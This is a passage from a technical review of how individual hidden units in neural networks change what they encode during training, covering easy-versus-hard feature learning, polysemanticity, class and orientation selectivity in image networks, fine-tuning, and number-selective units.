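In the 64-unit network that Lampinen and colleagues followed, the signal about the hard feature grew mostly in units that already carried the easy one. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found instead that some units learned the easy feature and continued to carry it, while other units later learned the hard one. Both results may be right, because the two experiments differ in many ways.

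### Easy units and hard units

Qiu and colleagues study what happens when an easy feature is a useful but unreliable shortcut. For example, if most photographs of cows in a collection show grass, a network can identify most of the cows by detecting grass. In their experiments, the network predicts a label from a string of bits. The hard feature always determines the label, while the easy feature depends on other bits and agrees with the label in a fraction λ of the examples. In the main experiments λ was 0.9, so a network that computed only the easy feature would be right 90% of the time.

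In one version of the experiment, the easy feature was a parity of 4 bits and the hard feature was a parity of 10. In the other, both features were staircases, with 7 terms for the easy one and 14 for the hard one. Each staircase feature was +1 if its sum was at least zero and −1 otherwise. The network had one hidden layer of 100 rectifiers, and every training step used new examples.

Late in training, the hidden units could be sorted into two groups by their incoming weights. "Spurious" neurons had larger weights on the easy feature's bits, and "core" neurons had larger weights on the hard feature's bits. Tracing these weights back through training showed that almost all the spurious neurons had kept their weights concentrated on the easy bits. The core neurons had not responded to those bits when the network learned the easy feature, and only gradually developed large weights on the hard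 bits. The units divided this way both with parities, where the network learned the easy feature well before the hard one, and with staircases, where it learned both at the same time.

Qiu and colleagues show these histories in plots of randomly chosen units but don't report how many units each group contained or how many were exceptions. The sorting rule also makes a clean division more likely, because it assigns every unit to one of two groups, even a unit with substantial weights on both sets of bits. Weights on the easy bits tend to persist, so a unit that had large ones early on would count as a core neuron only if its weights on the hard bits outgrew them.

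A better test of the division is to retrain only the last layer, leaving the hidden units unchanged. Qiu and colleagues did this with balanced data, in which the easy feature no longer predicted the label. The table shows the average size of the outgoing weights in the parity task.

| | Core neurons | Spurious neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.53 | 0.97 |
| Retrained on the original data | 0.57 | 0.16 |
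| Retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 |

Retraining on balanced data almost disconnected the spurious neurons, and the network's answers followed the hard feature more closely. The staircase task gave a similar result. The network could therefore compute the hard feature with almost no input from the spurious neurons, so those neurons probably carried little of the hard signal. Retraining helped most early in training, so the hidden units already carried useful information about the hard feature that the original output was not using well.

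Qiu and colleagues also examined a four-layer network trained on staircases of 10 and 14 terms with λ = 0.9. They sorted the first layer's units into core and spurious neurons by their weights on the input bits, then each later layer's units by their weights on the two groups in the layer before. Core neurons mostly took input from core neurons, and spurious neurons from spurious ones, so the division extends beyond the first layer.

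Qiu and colleagues' evidence from image networks is weaker. They retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 once for the easy feature and once for the hard one, and counted the units with large weights each time. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background is the shortcut, 135 units had large weights for the hard feature, 72 for the easy feature, and only 6 for both. On two other datasets the overlaps were 5 and 12 units. But the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, so random selections of the same sizes would share about 5, 3 and 10 units on the three datasets, slightly fewer than they found. The overlaps are small because each readout needs few units, so they don't show that training keeps the two features apart.

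### How the easy feature slows the hard one

The hard feature took longer to learn when the easy feature was simpler or agreed with the label more often. Even an easy feature almost as complex as the hard one slowed learning. Learning time changed little with the correlation up to about λ = 0.8, then rose steeply. The network eventually learned the hard feature perfectly even at λ = 0.99.

Qiu and colleagues explain the slowing by looking at what remains to be learned once the network has made the best use of the easy feature. At λ = 0.9, the best it can do with the easy feature alone is to give the answer that the feature suggests a probability of 90%. The push on each example equals the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. This is 0.1 on the 90% of examples where the two features agree, and 0.9 on the 10% where they disagree. The average push is

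0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18,

compared with 0.5 at the start of training, when the network gives both answers equal probability. The signal for the hard feature is therefore only 0.36 times as strong as it would be without the correlation. In general the factor is 4λ(1 − λ).

| λ | Strength of the signal | Slowdown if the signal stays this weak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 1.04 times |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
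| 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 25 times |

Qiu and colleagues describe the steep rise as a threshold, but this smooth formula produces a similar curve. The simpler the easy feature is, the sooner the network learns it, so the hard feature's signal is weak for more of training and the delay is longer.

The calculation also helps explain why other units do not pick up the easy feature later. The examples where the features agree and those where they disagree each contribute 0.09 to the average push. The rest of the network therefore trains as if on balanced data, in which the easy feature does not predict the label. Units outside the easy group still receive a signal about the hard bits, but no longer about the easy ones.

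The easy units can become unable to learn the hard feature. As with the target x₁ + x₂x₃x₄x₅, the average gradient on each hard weight is zero if the easy bits alone decide whether a unit is active. Qiu and colleagues say this happens when each easy weight is larger than all the hard weights combined. That condition is not quite enough, because four equal easy weights cancel out on 6 of the 16 patterns of four bits, and the hard bits can then decide whether the unit is active.

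These arguments better explain why a division lasts than how it begins, because they assume that the network already has one part that computes the easy feature and another that is free to learn the hard one. Qiu and colleagues say it would be difficult to prove that the two parts stay separate.

### Why the easy signal lasts

At λ = 0.9, the easy feature remained easy to recover from the hidden layer after long training, even when Qiu and colleagues penalised large weights. At λ of about 0.6, the easy feature became harder to recover and the weights of the easy units shrank as the network learned the hard feature. This fits the earlier experiment by Hermann and Lampinen, in which an easy signal declined when it matched the label 65% of the time. Whether an easy signal fades therefore depends on how well the easy feature predicts the label, as well as on the shared label.

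Suppose the easy units add p times the easy feature to the output, and the hard units add q times the hard feature. The loss is

λ · ln(1 + e^(−(q+p))) + (1 − λ) · ln(1 + e^(−(q−p))).

When q = 0, the best p is ln(λ/(1 − λ)), or 2.2 at λ = 0.9. As long as the network is not completely certain about the hard feature, the easy feature provides useful extra evidence, so the best p stays above zero. Setting the derivative to zero shows that as q grows without limit, the best p falls to half its original value, 1.1, and not to zero as Qiu and colleagues write. This makes the case for persistence stronger. At λ = 0.6, the best p also halves, from 0.41 to 0.20. The formula therefore explains why an easy signal can last, but not why it lasts so much better at 0.9 than at 0.6.

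### How the two experiments differ

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Two, one per feature | One label |
| Relation between the features | Independent | Agree in 90% of examples |
| Easy feature | One bit | 4-bit parity or 7-term staircase |
| Hard feature | 4-bit parity | 10-bit parity or 14-term staircase |
| Hidden units examined | 64, in the last of four layers | 100, in the only layer |
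| Measure | Variance of activations | Incoming weights |
| Training data | 4,096 fixed examples | New examples at every step |

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how the signals are measured. Most units in the 64-unit network ended with a stronger signal for the easy feature than for the hard one, so sorting units by their larger signal would classify most of them as easy units. The few that became more selective for the hard bits would look much like core neurons. But measurement cannot explain all of the disagreement, because a first-layer unit with almost no weight on the hard bits cannot carry much of a hard signal under any measure.

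The number of outputs is a more promising explanation. With one label, a unit has a single outgoing weight, which scales its easy and hard signals together. If that weight grows to strengthen the hard signal, the easy signal also grows, even though its best size is shrinking. With a separate output for each feature, a unit has an outgoing weight for each one, and a stronger easy signal continues to reduce the loss on the easy output. A single label would therefore discourage units from carrying both features more than separate outputs would, though nobody has tested this directly.

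Depth could also affect whether the same units carry both features. A first-layer unit has to pick out the hard feature's bits from the inputs, and large weights on the easy bits can prevent that. In a four-layer network, earlier layers may already have computed most of both features, so a unit in the last layer can add the two signals. The four-layer network that Qiu and colleagues examined still divided its units between the features, so depth alone is unlikely to cause sharing, but it may do so when combined with separate outputs.

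The kind of easy feature and the starting weights could also contribute. An easy parity requires a nonlinear computation, whereas a single bit only has to pass through the layers unchanged. Qiu and colleagues used the PyTorch library's default starting weights, which have a variance of 1/(3n) for a unit with n inputs. This is several times smaller than the variance that preserves signals from layer to layer. Theories of learning from very small weights predict that later features appear in previously dormant units, which would make different units more likely to carry the easy and hard features.

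The training data seem less important. In Merrill and colleagues' networks, previously inactive units took over even though the training set was fixed.

To find out which difference matters, researchers could train networks on three tasks with the same two features:

- two outputs, with independent features
- two outputs, with features that agree in 90% of examples
- one label, with an easy feature that agrees with it in 90% of examples

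A task with one label and independent features would not work, since the network would have no use for the easy feature. For each of the other tasks, researchers could train networks with one and with four hidden layers, and calculate the correlation across units between the signal for the easy feature early in training and the signal for the hard feature at the end. A positive correlation would mean that the same units tend to take on both features, and a negative one that different units do. If the sign changed between the two tasks in which the features agree on 90% of examples, the shared label would be responsible. If it changed between the two tasks with two outputs, the correlation between the features would be responsible.

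Such a study should compare shares of variance as well as raw variance, to rule out effects of scale. It should also measure the units on inputs where the features are independent. If the features agree on 90% of inputs, their correlation is 0.8, so a unit that carried only the easy feature would appear to carry the hard one too, with 64% (0.8²) as much variance.

### Sharing by accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that a unit can come to respond to several unrelated features even when there are enough units for every feature to have its own. The usual explanation for such units is that the network has more features to represent than it has units.

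*Incidental polysemanticity*, a shorter account of the same work, describes the model as an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. It has one hidden layer, with the same weights going into that layer as coming out of it. Training also penalises the total size of the hidden activations. Early on, learning to reproduce a feature strengthens each of its weights in proportion to the weight's current size, while the penalty reduces every weight by about the same amount. The largest weight therefore grows while the others shrink to zero, and each feature ends up on a single unit. According to Lecomte, the penalty was strong enough to complete this process.

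Chance decides which unit takes on a feature, because the random starting weights determine which unit has the largest weight for it. Two features can therefore start on the same unit. With 100 features and 1,000 units, there are 4,950 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting on the same unit, so about five pairs should do so. Training can then strengthen the overlap. Lecomte et al. found that noise in the units can have a similar effect to the penalty.

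This result depends on the features never appearing in the same input. A shared unit then causes little confusion, but if the features often appear together, the network has to distinguish each one alone from both together, and training may separate them into different units. Lecomte has agreed that the result is probably very sensitive to this assumption, but considers it fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that a unit's response to several features does not by itself show why it carries them.

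Accidental sharing is a poor explanation for the 64-unit result, partly because the two features appeared together in a quarter of the examples. More importantly, accidental sharing would put the hard feature's signal on units that carry the easy feature no more often than on other units, so it cannot explain a link between a unit's early signal for the easy feature and its final signal for the hard one.

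Overlap in larger networks can be just as hard to interpret. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) compared the 30% of units in GPT-2, an early language model, that were most active on each of two classes of film review. The two sets overlapped by more than 60%, whereas random sets would overlap by about 30%. But units that are highly active on all text would appear in both sets even if they carried no information about a review's class.

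### Sharing because it is faster

Units that serve several purposes can learn faster, and *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a systematic cause of sharing. The paper analyses rectifier networks by finding an equivalent network of linear modules that switch on for some inputs and off for others. A rectifier unit already behaves this way, since it is linear when active and outputs zero otherwise. Units that switch on for the same inputs can be treated as one module, and the theory of deep linear networks then predicts how fast each module learns.

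In Jarvis and colleagues' main task, the input names an object and one of three contexts. Some of the object's properties are correct answers in every context, and others in only one. They found that one module was active in all three contexts and learned the average answer, while three others, each active in two contexts, learned the rest. No units were specific to a single context.

A small calculation shows how shared units can give a context-specific answer. Call the contexts A, B and C, and let AB be 1 in contexts A and B and 0 in C, with AC and BC defined in the same way. Then

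½ · (AB + AC − BC)

is 1 in context A and 0 in the other two. Each module alone gives wrong answers in one of its contexts, and the others cancel the errors.

Sharing is faster because a module that is active on more examples can receive a stronger learning signal. Jarvis and colleagues prove that removing input features or outputs from a module can never strengthen its strongest mode, and so can never speed up the learning of that mode. For this dataset, shared modules were the fastest arrangement that a network with one hidden layer could implement, and the loss of this arrangement matched the real network's throughout training. The researchers established the last step of this argument by simulating the two remaining candidates.

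With four or five contexts, each context module was active in all but one context, so sharing increased. Sharing also persisted in networks with a second hidden layer. Their first-layer units were active on every input, while the second layer again contained modules active in two of the three contexts. The match with theory was less exact because learning times varied between runs.

Sharing a unit across contexts is not quite the same as using it for both an easy and a hard feature. The simplest part of this task, the average answer, had its own module, and other units learned the rest, which resembles the division that Qiu and colleagues found. From the start of training, each module also switched on and off for the same inputs, which suggests that a unit's initial response can influence which part of the task it takes on.

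Learning speed can favour either sharing or specialisation, depending on the data. In a simpler experiment, Jarvis and colleagues trained a network with 128 hidden units on four examples arranged as a two-bit parity problem, with a third input that also separated the two classes, by a distance of 2Δ. When Δ was above about 0.82, the network behaved as if it had two modules, one for each class. Below that, it behaved as if it had four, each active on a single example. In both cases, the network followed the arrangement that learned faster.

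The approach is most useful when a network reduces to a few modules, because an equivalent network with many modules is as hard to understand as the original. Applying it to the 64-unit task would require identifying which units switch on together while the network learns the parity, which nobody appears to have done.

### Training can narrow a unit's response

A unit can also lose part of what it first encoded. Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, in *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations* (2026), trained networks to sort 30 patterns into two classes. Each input had 500 numbers, all with added random noise, and five of them marked the pattern. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,000 rectifiers.

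Within one of the two classes, the influential units' average incoming sums, measured before the rectifier, rose for patterns where they were already high and fell for patterns where they were low. Some units ended up distinguishing patterns within a class more strongly than they distinguished the two classes, although the labels contained no information about individual patterns. Different units specialised in different patterns, depending on their random starting weights.

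Peiffer and colleagues attribute this to the rectifier and to difficult examples, whose noise makes them resemble the opposite class. After about six epochs (passes through the training data), the network classified most examples correctly, and the difficult ones accounted for most of the loss. To correct the difficult examples of one class, training lowers a unit's response, which also lowers its response to similar patterns in the other class. Examples of those patterns can push the response back up only if they activate the unit, because the rectifier blocks the gradient from those that don't. A pattern that rarely activates the unit therefore has fewer examples pushing the response up than one that often does. The response to the rarely activating pattern falls further, until other units have to classify that pattern.

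When Peiffer and colleagues removed the rectifier, reduced the noise or used a single hidden unit, the effect disappeared and accuracy fell to about 80%. This shows that each condition matters in their setting, but it is weaker evidence for their explanation, which they describe as an intuition. They also tested only simple artificial data and examined the units that had the most influence after training.

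This experiment shows how training can make a small initial preference permanent, but its patterns were about equally complex, so it does not show what happens when one feature is harder than another. If a unit responds strongly to an easy feature and only weakly to a hard one, the same process could suppress the hard signal before it grows. In the 64-unit network, any such suppression was evidently too weak to stop hard signals from growing in many easy units.

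### Units trained to differ

Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning*, tracked how the eight units of a network divided up features. Each image had eight rows of eight pixels, and each row had a one-half probability of containing a horizontal bar, independently of the other rows. An image therefore contained eight bits of information, and each unit could carry at most one bit.

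Each unit learned by a local rule instead of backpropagation, the usual method of calculating how every weight affects the loss at the network's output. The rule adjusted the unit's own weights to increase its unique information, meaning information from the image that the other units' outputs did not already provide. Makkeh and colleagues calculated this by splitting the information in a unit's output into parts. The other parts are redundant information, which both the image and the other units provide, and synergistic information, which is available only from the two together.

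Early in training, the units competed for bars, and two units that settled on the same bar could get stuck because each reduced the other's unique information. Makkeh and colleagues therefore shrank the weights on the image after every time step during the first half of training, which kept the units' responses noisy and gave them more time to settle on different bars. Almost all the units then settled on a bar of their own. Assigning bars at random would have given all eight units different bars in only about 0.2% of runs.

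At the end of training, each unit carried 0.77 bits of unique information on average. Makkeh and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall from one bit to incomplete learning and weak interactions between units. Two units rarely encoded the same bar. When they did, both had little unique information and a lot of redundant information, which made the duplication easy to detect.

The learning rule in this network rewarded units for carrying different signals, which ordinary training with backpropagation does not do. If two units carry the same signal, the network can give each half the outgoing weight, and its output and loss are the same as if one unit carried the signal alone.

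## Do units in image networks keep what they first encode?

Many units in image networks respond to different features at the end of training than they did early on. Counting these units is harder than in the experiments with bits, because nobody can list all the features of a photograph in advance, and several of the best-known results are averages over whole layers. A layer's average can stay the same while every unit in it changes, so only repeated measurements of the same unit can show whether it kept its first feature.

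### Class selectivity rises, then falls

Ranadive and colleagues trained ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 90 epochs. After every epoch, they used 50,000 validation images to compute each channel's class selectivity index, which compares its response to the class that activates it most with its response to the other classes. Average selectivity jumped during the first epoch in all four of the network's successive blocks of layers. It then fell over the next three to five epochs in the first three blocks and slowly levelled off, but stayed high in the last block.

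Average selectivity settled at about 0.7 in the last block, 0.4 in the third, and between 0.2 and 0.3 in the first two. A channel with an index of 0.7 responds 5.7 times as strongly to its top class as to the others, and one with an index of 0.4 responds 2.3 times as strongly. When Ranadive and colleagues saved a network ten times per epoch, selectivity had already risen after 2,000 batches, a fifth of the way through the first epoch.

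The early peak in selectivity depends on the network. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, selectivity rose early only in the last two blocks, although all the blocks settled at about the same levels as in ResNet-50. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the smaller networks have too few layers and channels to show the full effect.

These figures are averages over the channels in a block or layer, so they do not show how any one channel changed. The index is also based on whichever class a channel prefers at each epoch, so a channel that preferred sharks after one epoch and teapots after ten could have the same index both times.

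A falling index also does not mean that a channel has lost information about the class it responds to most strongly. Suppose its mean response is 3 to that class and 1 to the others, giving an index of 0.5. If the means later rise to 8 and 5, the index drops to 0.23, even though the gap between them has grown from 2 to 3. Like the share of variance, the index can fall because the channel has begun to respond to other things.

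The paper's main conclusion is that the class-selective channels in a trained network's early and middle layers are a vestige of the first epochs. If so, most channels that are selective at the end of training should also have been selective when selectivity peaked, and they should still prefer the same class. The averages are consistent with this, but they would look the same if the early selective channels had all lost their selectivity and others had gained some. Comparing each channel's selectivity index and preferred class at epochs 1 and 90 would show which happened.

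### Does the network need the early selectivity?

Ranadive and colleagues also ablated channels at different points in training, again either in random order or with the most selective first. They rescaled every accuracy curve to run from 0 to 100 because a network is much less accurate after one epoch than at the end of training.

In the first and third blocks, and less clearly in the second, removing the selective channels did more damage in the early epochs than later. Removing random channels did about the same damage at every epoch. Still, at every epoch, as in the fully trained network, removing random channels did more damage than removing selective ones in the first three blocks and less in the last.

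A channel that responds strongly to one class in a thousand is nearly inactive on most images, so setting it to zero changes very little. This may partly explain why random removal does more damage in the early and middle blocks.

A second experiment prevented the selectivity from developing. Ranadive and colleagues added a penalty to the loss,

loss = classification loss + 20 · (average selectivity of the first three blocks),

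and compared networks that had the penalty from the start with networks that had it from epoch 5, after the peak. Networks with the penalty from the start had clearly lower accuracy on both the training and the validation images. With the penalty from epoch 5, they did almost as well as normal networks. Starting the penalty at epoch 1, 2, 3 or 4 was also nearly harmless, so only the first epoch seems to be sensitive. The smaller ResNets also did worse with the penalty from the start than with the penalty from epoch 5.

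The effect of the penalty's timing depended on its strength. With a factor of 1 instead of 20, accuracy hardly changed no matter when the penalty began. With a factor of 5, accuracy was somewhat lower when the penalty began early than when it began late, and with 10 or 20 it was much lower.

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that early selectivity is critical for successful training. The experiment does show that training is sensitive to something in the first epoch, but the penalty may do harm in ways other than reducing selectivity. At the start, a network that gives all 1,000 classes equal probability has a classification loss of ln 1000, or 6.9. An average selectivity of 0.3 would add 6, making the penalty almost as large as the classification loss while the weights are still close to random. This might push each channel towards responding the same way to every image before it has learned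 anything useful, whereas by epoch 5 the network already has good features to preserve.

Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs was also harmful. In some of these runs, Ranadive and colleagues rewarded it in all four blocks during only the first epoch, using factors of just 1 and 5. They take the harm to mean that networks naturally learn about the right amount of selectivity. A simpler explanation could be that any strong additional training objective disrupts the first epoch. Applying a penalty of similar size to some unrelated property of the activations would help distinguish between these explanations.

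The damage was also reversible. When Ranadive and colleagues removed the penalty after four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20, but a network that kept the penalty for 60 epochs never did. A network therefore does not need selectivity in the first epoch to reach good final accuracy, though the recovering network may have gone through the same phase later.

### The explanation by shortcuts

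Early layers become class-selective even though the network has many later layers for telling classes apart. Ranadive and colleagues propose that this happens because the network is nearly linear at first, so all its layers learn crude class signals together. The early layers' signals would then reach the output through the ResNet's skip connections and serve as a shortcut until the later layers learn better ones.

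Their evidence comes from centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly two layers organise the same images. Let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity between the activations for images i and j in one layer, and Lᵢⱼ the similarity in another, both centred so that their averages are zero. In its basic form,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

CKA between two layers is 1 when the similarities between pairs of images in one layer are proportional to those in the other. Across six networks, CKA between the first and last blocks was high during the first few epochs and then dropped to a low level. The other pairs of blocks showed a similar trend.

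The similarity and its timing were measured, but the shortcut is an interpretation that Ranadive and colleagues describe as speculation. High similarity would be expected if the layers changed their inputs little, but it does not show that the output used the class signals from early layers. Selectivity and similarity fall at about the same time, which is weak evidence of a link because many other things also change quickly in the first epochs. Nakkiran and colleagues found a near-linear early phase, which lends the idea some support, though they did not look at hidden units.

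### Do units detect textures before objects?

Tracking a unit through training requires a way to name what it responds to at each checkpoint. Zhou and colleagues used the overlap score from Network Dissection to find the concept that best matched each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet as the network learned to recognise places such as kitchens and beaches.

Units that detect objects and object parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, or 2.56 million images. Zhou and colleagues write that they "do not find evidence of transitions across different concept categories during training". In particular, units did not become texture or material detectors before becoming object or part detectors.

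Individual units did change what they detected within a category. Zhou and colleagues plotted the histories of six units. One was already detecting snowy mountains at step 2,446. Two others first detected roads, but one later detected cars and the other airplanes. Zhou and colleagues classify roads, cars and airplanes as objects, so both units stayed within the same category.

Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Concept-Monitor*. They trained a ResNet-18 on 365,000 photographs of places for 40 epochs and followed units in its last block. To label a unit, they recorded its activity on a set of test images and chose the word that best matched the pattern. They measured the match with CLIP, a network trained on images and captions that can score how well a word fits an image.

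After one epoch, the units responded to lines, patterns and textures. The best label for unit 168, for example, was "zigzagged". No unit in the block had an object or scene as its label yet. By epoch 10 the units represented many concepts, including objects, and units 114 and 168 kept their new concepts for the remaining 30 epochs. Khan and colleagues tracked the same units over time, but they show the changes in detail for only three. About a fifth of the block's units matched any word well enough to count as interpretable.

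For comparison, Khan and colleagues trained a network with a learning rate so high that it reached only 3% accuracy. Its units remained clustered around a few concepts, so the spread into different concepts seems to come with successful learning and not just with more training steps.

The two studies agree fairly well about when object detectors appear. Khan and colleagues' network had seen 365,000 images at the first checkpoint and about 4 million at the second, and Zhou and colleagues' figure of 2.56 million lies in between. The studies disagree about what the units did before then. The labelling method probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Khan and colleagues report the same pattern when they label their units with Network Dissection. Differences in network design may contribute, and so may the way of counting. Zhou and colleagues plotted the number of distinct concepts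 that the layer detected, so a hundred units that all responded to zigzags early in training would add only one to the count.

*Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (2022) also describes units that move from simple patterns to objects. One unit first responded to dark backgrounds, then to circles with a dark eye, and finally to heads with a dark eye. To test whether such a change matters for the network's performance, the paper proposes replacing the unit's activity in the later network with its earlier activity and measuring how far accuracy falls. This is more informative than an ordinary ablation because it removes only what the unit has learned since the earlier checkpoint.

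A unit's label can change even if its first signal remains, because each method reports only the unit's best match. If a unit's response to cars grows until it exceeds its response to roads, the label changes even if the response to roads has not weakened. The 64 units that Lampinen and colleagues followed strengthened their easy signals while acquiring hard ones, and units in image networks could be doing the same when their labels change. Testing this would require plotting a unit's responses to its first and last concepts throughout training.

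### The training task decides how far units move

Some training methods leave more units detecting simple features. Khan and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images slightly altered to fool it. They used ResNet-18s that classified small photographs into ten classes. The mix of concepts that units in the last block detected looked similar in both networks until about epoch 5 and then diverged. At the end, the adversarially trained network had 30 units that detected colours, and the ordinary one had 2. The ordinary network had 15 units for dogs, 11 for cars and 10 for cats, while the adversarially trained one had 1, 3 and 3.

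Khan and colleagues suggest that small alterations easily disrupt the fine patterns that identify objects but leave colours intact. The counts of units at each epoch don't show whether the 30 colour units were the ones that had detected colours at the start.

In *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Neural Representations via Feature Visualization at Scale* (2023), Kuntala, Sharma and colleagues took a different approach that needs no list of concepts. For each hidden unit, they generated an artificial image that activates it as strongly as possible. They produced over a million of these images at successive stages of training and compared them.

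The network learned by SimCLR, a method that uses no labels and trains the network to recognise that two altered copies of a photograph belong together. When the alterations included random colour changes, the high-level features kept becoming more diverse throughout training. Without colour changes, the low-level features were more diverse and the high-level ones developed less.

A likely reason is that two copies of a photograph with unchanged colours are easy to match by colour alone. Once the network matches them mostly by colour, learning complex features improves its matching less. This would be another case of the effect Qiu and colleagues measured, in which a useful easy feature slows the learning of a hard one.

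The method produces an image for each unit at each stage, so it can follow the same unit through training. But the main finding is about the diversity of features across many units. A preferred image also shows only what excites a unit most, and a unit's strongest responses can be unrepresentative of its other responses, as with the unit that favoured Monarch butterflies.

### A simple feature that deep layers lose

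A unit is orientation-selective if it responds more to edges or stripes at some angles than at others. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) measured how this selectivity develops in OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a large transformer trained to match images with captions. They tested public checkpoints of the network with striped patterns at 36 angles.

For each unit, they calculated

OSI = |Σ r(θ) · e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ),

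where r(θ) is the unit's response to stripes at angle θ, minus its lowest response at any angle. One can picture each response as an arrow of length r(θ) that points in the direction 2θ. The angle is doubled because stripes look the same after half a turn. If the unit responds equally to several evenly spaced angles, the arrows cancel and the index is 0. If it responds to only one angle, the index is 1. Mohan and colleagues also counted how many units in each layer had a higher index than chance would explain, using shuffled angles for comparison.

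The early layers, which were the most selective, reached their final level of selectivity very early in training. The deeper layers gradually lost selectivity over many epochs. By the end of training, the network had more orientation-selective units in its early and middle layers than an untrained copy did, and its deep layers were less selective.

Mohan and colleagues measured the hidden units inside each transformer block because these units keep their identity from one checkpoint to the next. But they report only the average index and the fraction of selective units in each layer. It remains unknown whether a deep unit that initially preferred vertical stripes later lost that preference completely, or how many early units changed their preferred angle.

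Mohan and colleagues interpret the decline in orientation selectivity in the deep layers as a switch to semantic content, meaning what the image shows. The checkpoint experiment measured only orientation, so it supports a shift away from orientation but not a shift towards semantic content. A layer may also retain information about orientation even when its units become less selective for it. In a separate analysis, Mohan and colleagues found that a linear readout could still recover orientation at different depths, even where the layer no longer organised images by it.

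Because the index subtracts the lowest response, a unit whose responses range from 10.0 to 10.1 can score as high as one whose responses range from 0 to 10. A high score therefore shows that a unit prefers an angle, but not that its response changes much with angle.

Together with the class selectivity results, this suggests that a unit's depth affects which kinds of selectivity it keeps. Early layers in the ResNet-50s lost much of their class selectivity, and deep layers in the transformer lost much of their orientation selectivity. In both cases, selectivity persisted best in the layers where one would expect it to be most useful. The experiment with 64 units could not have shown an effect of depth because it followed a single layer.

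### Units that change when the task changes

Fine-tuning, or training a finished network further on new data, offers a cleaner test because each unit starts with a feature it has already learned. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one AlexNet from recognising objects to recognising places, and another from places to objects. They compared the label that best matched each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer before and after fine-tuning.

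Slightly more than half of the units kept their concept, 139 when the network moved from objects to places and 135 when it moved from places to objects. In the move to places, two units that had detected dogs began to detect horses and cows, which often appear in pictures of pastures and corrals. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, an earlier account of this work, Zhou, Bau and Torralba describe a unit that changed from detecting the colour green to detecting baseball fields.

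The old and new concepts usually had something in common. Of the 117 units that changed concept when the network was fine-tuned from objects to places, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with a similar colour. Another 13 switched to a similar type of object, and only 8 showed no clear resemblance. This would make sense if fine-tuning adjusts a unit's existing response rather than building a new one. But resemblance in shape, texture or colour is a loose standard, and it would help to know how often two randomly chosen concepts meet it.

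Some units changed labels several times during fine-tuning. One went from white dogs to the colour white, then to a crystalline texture, and finally to waterfalls. Fine-tuning can therefore move a unit from one category of concept to another. Zhou and colleagues did not find such changes when they trained a network from scratch.

Units can also move from complex features to simple ones. Khan and colleagues took a 34-layer ResNet trained to recognise objects and fine-tuned it to grade photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Afterwards, fewer units detected objects and scenes, while as many or more detected textures and materials. The signs of disease include small dots, so textures are more useful for this task than objects. The move towards complex features in ordinary training therefore reflects what the training task requires.

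### Number-selective units

Research on number sense provides the most detailed count of what happens to individual units. As described earlier, some units respond most to a particular number of dots even in networks that have never learned to count. Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) studied what happens to these units when a network learns to count, in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*.

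Mistry and colleagues started with a network that had already learned to recognise objects and whose four layers were modelled on visual areas of the brain. They trained it to report the number of dots in an image, from one to nine. Accuracy rose from 13% to 77% in the first epoch and to 99.6% after 50 epochs. They identified the number-sensitive units before this training and checked the same units afterwards. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

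| Layer | Kept its preferred number | Switched to another | No longer sensitive to number | Kept, among those still sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19.7% | 25% | 55% | 44% |
| Second | 33.5% | 41% | 26% | 45% |
| Third | 25.5% | 68% | 7% | 27% |
| Last | 13.6% | 86% | 0% | 14% |

In the last layer, nearly all units that had been sensitive to number remained so, but very few kept the same preferred number. If preferences had been reassigned at random among nine equally common numbers, 11% of units would have kept theirs. The actual figure was only slightly higher, so a unit's initial preference barely predicted its final one. In the first two layers, units that remained sensitive to number kept their preference far more often than expected by chance.

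Mistry and colleagues also used a stricter definition, which counts a unit only if it responds to number and not to other properties of the image, such as the size of the dots. By this definition, only 2.9% of the number units in the last layer kept their preference, 17% switched, and 80% no longer qualified. Every unit that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one, under which almost none were lost. The 80% must therefore have remained sensitive to number while also becoming sensitive to other properties.

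The network's accuracy did not depend on the units that kept their original preference. Disconnecting them from the output left accuracy at 99.7%, while disconnecting all the other units in the last layer reduced it to 25%. But by the stricter definition, only about 50 of the layer's roughly 25,000 units (0.2%) kept their preference, and removing any 50 units would probably have had little effect. Removing random groups of the same size would show whether the persistent units are less important than others.

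The turnover continued after the network had become accurate. At any epoch, more than half of the units that met the stricter definition were transient, meaning they had neither kept a preference from before training nor reached their final one. Some of this may be noise, because a unit close to the statistical threshold can cross it repeatedly while its responses hardly change. Plotting each unit's average response to all nine numbers over time would separate real changes of preference from small movements around the threshold.

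## Do units in language models keep what they first encode?

Many units in language models encode a feature for only part of training, even when the model keeps using that feature. Units that the model relies on heavily tend to encode their feature for longer, although the parts of the network that read this signal can change.

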